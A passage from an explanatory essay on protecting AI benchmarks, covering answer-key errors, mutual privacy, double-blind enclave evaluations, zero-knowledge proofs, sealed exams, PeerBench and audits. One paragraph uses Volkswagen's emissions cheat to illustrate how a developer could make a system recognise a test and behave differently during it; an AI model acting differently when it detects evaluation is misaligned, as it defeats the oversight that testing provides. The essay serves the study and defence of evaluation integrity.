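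Statistics on each question would help more. The College Board's specialists monitor how every SAT question performs, and the owner of an AI test could do the same. If eight of the ten best models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, the key is worth rechecking. This doesn't work on tests that hardly any model can do, such as FrontierMath when it was new. Publishing the statistics is also risky, because a developer that logged the questions could use the statistics to work out the key. The owner could publish statistics only for retired questions and show the rest to an auditor.

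Correcting a test's answer key can change which model looks better. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a cleaned version of GSM8K, a school arithmetic test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned version.

### The case for mutual privacy

A public design doesn't stop a developer from recording the questions that arrive through its API. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators and developers need equal protection from each other.

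They define the problem with sets. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it needs from the other side, with the subscript M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A privacy problem arises if P_M overlaps with R_E or P_E overlaps with R_M, and it is mutual if both pairs overlap. In the food-aid test, the evaluator might need details of how the developer trained its chatbot, which the developer regards as trade secrets. The developer might want to watch the test to check that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, and would then see the questions the evaluator wants to keep private.

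Bucknall and colleagues say existing arrangements mostly protect the developer. Evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part.

Evaluators may sometimes want to hide the testing method as well as the questions. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used steering position, speed and air pressure to detect official emissions tests, and cut pollution only during those tests. Volkswagen could write this software because it knew the test procedure in detail. This counts somewhat against Truong and colleagues' proposal, since a very detailed public design could help a developer recognise a test.

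Secrecy about methods can also keep developers from helping evaluators. After METR's predecessor tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might still waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but the three researchers think independence may be worth that.

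### Double-blind testing in protected hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed that a model's owner and a benchmark's owner each encrypt their files for an enclave, which would run the test and release only the results. The paper's alternative was to give both files to a trusted third party.

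OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tried the hardware approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test that used GPT-2, an open-source model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows from a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing confidential information.

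A more realistic trial followed in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced on 27 August that outsiders had tested a Google DeepMind model without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, brought AILuminate prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed.
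2. One side rents the machine. It can switch the machine off but has no other special rights.
3. Both sides obtain a signed report of the software on the machine and compare it with what they expect.
4. If necessary, each side provides a mock model or mock test that contains no secrets, so that the other can write compatible code.
5. Each side uploads its real files through an encrypted connection. Code runs only if both approve it. Either side may black out parts of its code, as long as those parts call only approved functions that can't send data out.
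6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

AVERI then decrypted the model's replies and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with prompts of its own, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The signed report in step 3 is called an attestation. It contains a hash of each layer of software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the report with a key derived from secrets built into it at the factory, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. The report also includes a new random number sent by the user, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. A hash is useful only if people know which software it belongs to, so Trask and colleagues want every layer above the chip's own firmware to come from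 public source code that anyone can rebuild to get the same hash.

The pilot did not meet that standard. Gemini ran partly on proprietary code that AVERI could neither fully inspect nor restrict to approved functions. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, because that requires private signing keys. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement.

Google's several roles are a bigger weakness. The framework assumes that a leak would require the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer to collude, and that they have little reason to. In this pilot, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing. But the arrangement improves on an API, because the prompts could no longer end up in a training set by accident through an ordinary log file.

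Trask and colleagues put the extra computing below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's 2023 description of its chips. They didn't report measuring it in the pilot, and they gave no test scores or total cost. They found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing. The side that rents the enclave pays for it, while donors have paid for much of the software. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Coefficient Giving funded the work for several years, and Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the early funders. NIST has arranged to use OpenMined's software in its own research on evaluations.

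Bucknall and colleagues had objected that the 2024 test revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. In 2026 Google withheld some code from AVERI, which protects the model better but requires the evaluator to take more on trust. Larger models will be harder to test this way, because Flash Lite ran on a single H100 chip and the largest models need many. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the output of one protected chip may then give auditors too little information.

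### Proving which model took the test

A customer also needs to know that the model on sale is the one that was tested. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the enclave compresses the developer's model and publishes signed hashes of the full and compressed versions. Anyone who trusts the enclave can then confirm that the compressed model came from the original.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify a statement without seeing the data behind it. The developer proves that it has a model that achieves a given score, and can later prove that the model answering a customer has the same weights. The proof reveals the general type of model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer sees the entire test, so the scheme makes scores checkable but doesn't prevent contamination.

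None of these methods can show whether the answer key is right. A developer that receives questions through its API can complain about a bad one, as the three SAT students did. Double-blind testing could make errors last longer because the developer never sees the questions. Repeated scores still reveal something about a hidden test, as Blum and Hardt's attack shows, so the evaluator would have to limit the number of runs.

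To measure how much protection enclaves give, an evaluator could randomly split a new private test in two, send one half through the ordinary API, use the other only in enclaves, and compare later models' scores on the two halves. With 1,000 questions in each half and scores near 50%, this comparison could reliably detect an advantage of about six percentage points on the API half. It could miss a leak that had a smaller effect or affected both halves.

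### Exams with an end date

Exam organisers can avoid many of these difficulties by using each question only once. Cruz and Aji propose an "LLM Olympiad" modelled on school contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers would know the rules in advance, including limits on time and text length, but not what types of task to expect. They would submit their models before seeing any tasks. The organisers would test every entry with the same software and then release the tasks and code.

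The organisers would also publish a hash of the encrypted exam beforehand, so anyone could later confirm they hadn't changed it. People who wrote tasks could not enter models. If the organisers found a scoring bug, they would disclose it, fix it and retest everyone.

This plan deals well with selective reporting, because a developer could still try 27 variants privately but would have to choose one before seeing the exam. The plan works less well for commercial models that stay on their developers' servers. The organisers couldn't be sure that a developer hadn't changed the model during the exam or sent the questions to a different system. Cruz and Aji would report those results separately and repeat a few questions to look for inconsistent answers, but this wouldn't expose a stronger model that answers consistently.

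Nobody has held an LLM Olympiad, but parts of the idea are much older. TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, uses surprise topics and central judging.

Sculley and colleagues go further, arguing that evaluators who have to choose between robustness and reproducibility should choose robustness. They recommend competitions in which many teams attempt a new task at the same time, producing a record of how models did at that moment. They did the work at Kaggle, which Google owns and which has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

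The two proposals conflict less than their wording suggests, because Cruz and Aji would also give up years of reusing the same questions on new models. Their test would be robust during the exam, and afterwards anyone could audit the questions or repeat the test on models that are still available.

### Results from actual competitions

Kaggle has hosted several contests with questions or answers that didn't exist when the entrants built their systems. The 1,625 teams in CAFA 5 predicted what certain proteins do, and the organisers graded them months later using newly published laboratory findings. The answers couldn't leak because nobody knew them yet. But this method is slow and requires a subject in which new answers arrive regularly.

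Mathematicians wrote new problems for the AI Mathematical Olympiad. The winning program solved 29 of 50 hidden problems in 2024, and the 2025 winner solved 34 from a harder set.

The Konwinski Prize's organisers froze the entries for three months and then tested them on bug reports filed in the meantime. The first winner, announced in July 2025, fixed 7.5% of the bugs, when the best published scores on SWE-bench Verified were about 75%. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but entrants also had to use limited hardware without an internet connection, which ruled out the strongest commercial models. The organisers would have needed to run the same entries on SWE-bench Verified to separate the causes.

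The winner received $50,000, and the prize's founder, Andy Konwinski, promised $1 million to the first open-source entry to score above 90%. Writing the tasks and running the entries also add to the cost, but Sculley and colleagues don't say how much.

Competitions can leak their answers in unexpected ways. In a contest to find artificial "alien" signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and forgotten to reset the timestamps, so entrants could get the answers from the file dates. Sculley and colleagues argue that thousands of competitors find such faults quickly because each can gain from them.

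Some benchmark owners regularly replace their questions. LiveBench draws questions from recent sources, such as news articles and scientific papers, keeps the newest questions private and releases older ones. Sculley and colleagues object that a model may already have seen a recent article online. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

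An owner can correct for differences in difficulty between exams by keeping an old open-weight model and giving it every new exam. Suppose this model scored 60% last year and scores 52% this year, so its odds of success have fallen from 1.5 to 1.08. A new model that scores 70% this year has odds of 2.33. Multiplying by 1.5/1.08 gives odds of about 3.2, so the new model would probably have scored about 76% last year. This assumes that the new questions are harder for both models to the same degree, so the owner should use several old models and check that they give similar corrections. These models should have been trained before either exam's questions became public.

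Releasing the questions afterwards is a poor option for some safety tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which would be as dangerous to publish after an exam as before it. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release of sensitive tasks or removing the dangerous parts, but outsiders couldn't fully audit what remained. For these tests, someone trustworthy has to inspect the questions in private.

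### PeerBench and shared control

In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose spreading that work among many people. They have built a prototype of PeerBench, a site where contributors write secret tests and other members review them. A contributor first registers a hash of the test and its scoring program. The models then take the test, and at least three reviewers rate its quality from −1 to 2. Reviewers see small random portions of the test as images, to make copying harder. After a while, PeerBench retires the test and publishes everything, including the models' answers.

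A test's weight in the final scores depends on its quality rating, q, and its contributor's reputation, ρ:

w = max{0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)}

A test with a rating of 0 from a contributor with a reputation of 200 gets a weight of 0.6, while a better test, rated 0.8, from a newcomer with no reputation gets only 0.56. Wohnig and colleagues say the formula is open to change, and reducing the role of reputation would be a sensible start.

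PeerBench's treatment of reviewers is more worrying. Their reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, and they can see one another's reviews. The only reviewer to notice a wrong answer may therefore lose reputation for disagreeing. Hiding reviews until all are submitted would reduce the pressure to conform. PeerBench could also reward reviewers whose objections are shown to be right once a test becomes public.

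The hashes show that nobody has swapped the test, but not that its answers are correct. The prototype also doesn't prevent contamination, because it prioritises immediate testing. Questions may reach a developer through one model and affect the score of the developer's next model. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the score to become fair once the older questions have retired. They also describe a stricter version in which all registered models take a new test at the same time. Developers would then have to wait, and contributors would have to supply many more questions.

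The paper suggests that NIST, MLCommons or a new nonprofit could host the service, paid for by modest submission fees and public money. Contributors and reviewers would put down deposits, which they could lose for misconduct. The paper doesn't estimate the running costs. Public funding would make the service less dependent on developers, but submission fees would keep it partly dependent on them.

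### Letting auditors see hidden questions

An owner could instead give a few independent experts access under a confidentiality agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' information, or a body that accredits evaluators. Accreditation would give outsiders some evidence of an evaluator's competence, but someone would still have to check the answers.

AVERI's role in the Google pilot was a step in this direction, since its staff handled MLCommons' secret prompts and graded the replies. But AVERI's representatives had also helped to define the hazards and the grading criteria, and an auditor with no part in the test's design would be more likely to question those choices. IOSCO's principles for financial benchmarks require an independent auditor, but an AI auditor would need to check the answers as well as compliance with the owner's rules. AEF-1's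 conflict-of-interest disclosures would also be useful.

A small random sample can be informative if the auditors reliably spot errors. If they would catch every error, and they check 60 questions and find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the answers are wrong. If they would catch only half of the errors, that limit rises to about 10%. If they would catch only one in eight, as FrontierMath's early reviewers seem to have done, it rises to 39%.

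To estimate how many errors the auditors miss, the owner could add 20 questions with deliberately wrong answers to the 60 and count how many of them the auditors find. At two hours a question and $100 an hour, checking all 80 would cost $16,000. If each question took an expert two working days, the audit would cost $128,000. These prices are illustrative, but they suggest that an audit is affordable for most tests and expensive for research mathematics.

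Either the owner or a regulator could pay the auditors. If the owner pays, someone else should choose them, and they should be free to publish the error rate, for the same reasons that apply to paid evaluators.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Problem solved | Problem left | Evidence so far | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public design, hidden content | Outsiders can judge the test's purpose and replicate it | Wrong answers in the key | Five case studies | Owner |
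| Double-blind testing | Developer doesn't receive the questions | Wrong answers, and trust in the hardware and cloud provider | Two pilots with one small model, no published scores | Whoever rents the enclave, with donors funding software |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Outsiders can verify a score on a secret model | Developer sees the test | A research system | Probably the developer |
| Sealed exam, released later | Early leaks and selective reporting; anyone can audit afterwards | Needs new questions each time; unsuitable for dangerous ones | Proposal, with older partial precedents | Organisers and sponsors |
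| One-off competitions | All entrants face new questions together | Strongest commercial models may be absent | Many contests, but few direct comparisons with fixed tests | Hosts and prize sponsors |
| Regularly replaced questions | Old leaks matter less; outsiders can audit retired questions | Changing difficulty and constant upkeep | In use, for example at LiveBench | Owner |
| PeerBench | No single owner controls the questions | Reviewers may conform; developers see live questions | Prototype | Submission fees and public funds |
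| Independent audit of hidden questions | Wrong answers can come to light without publication | Auditors miss errors | Mostly owners' own reviews and outside audits of public tests | Owner or regulator |
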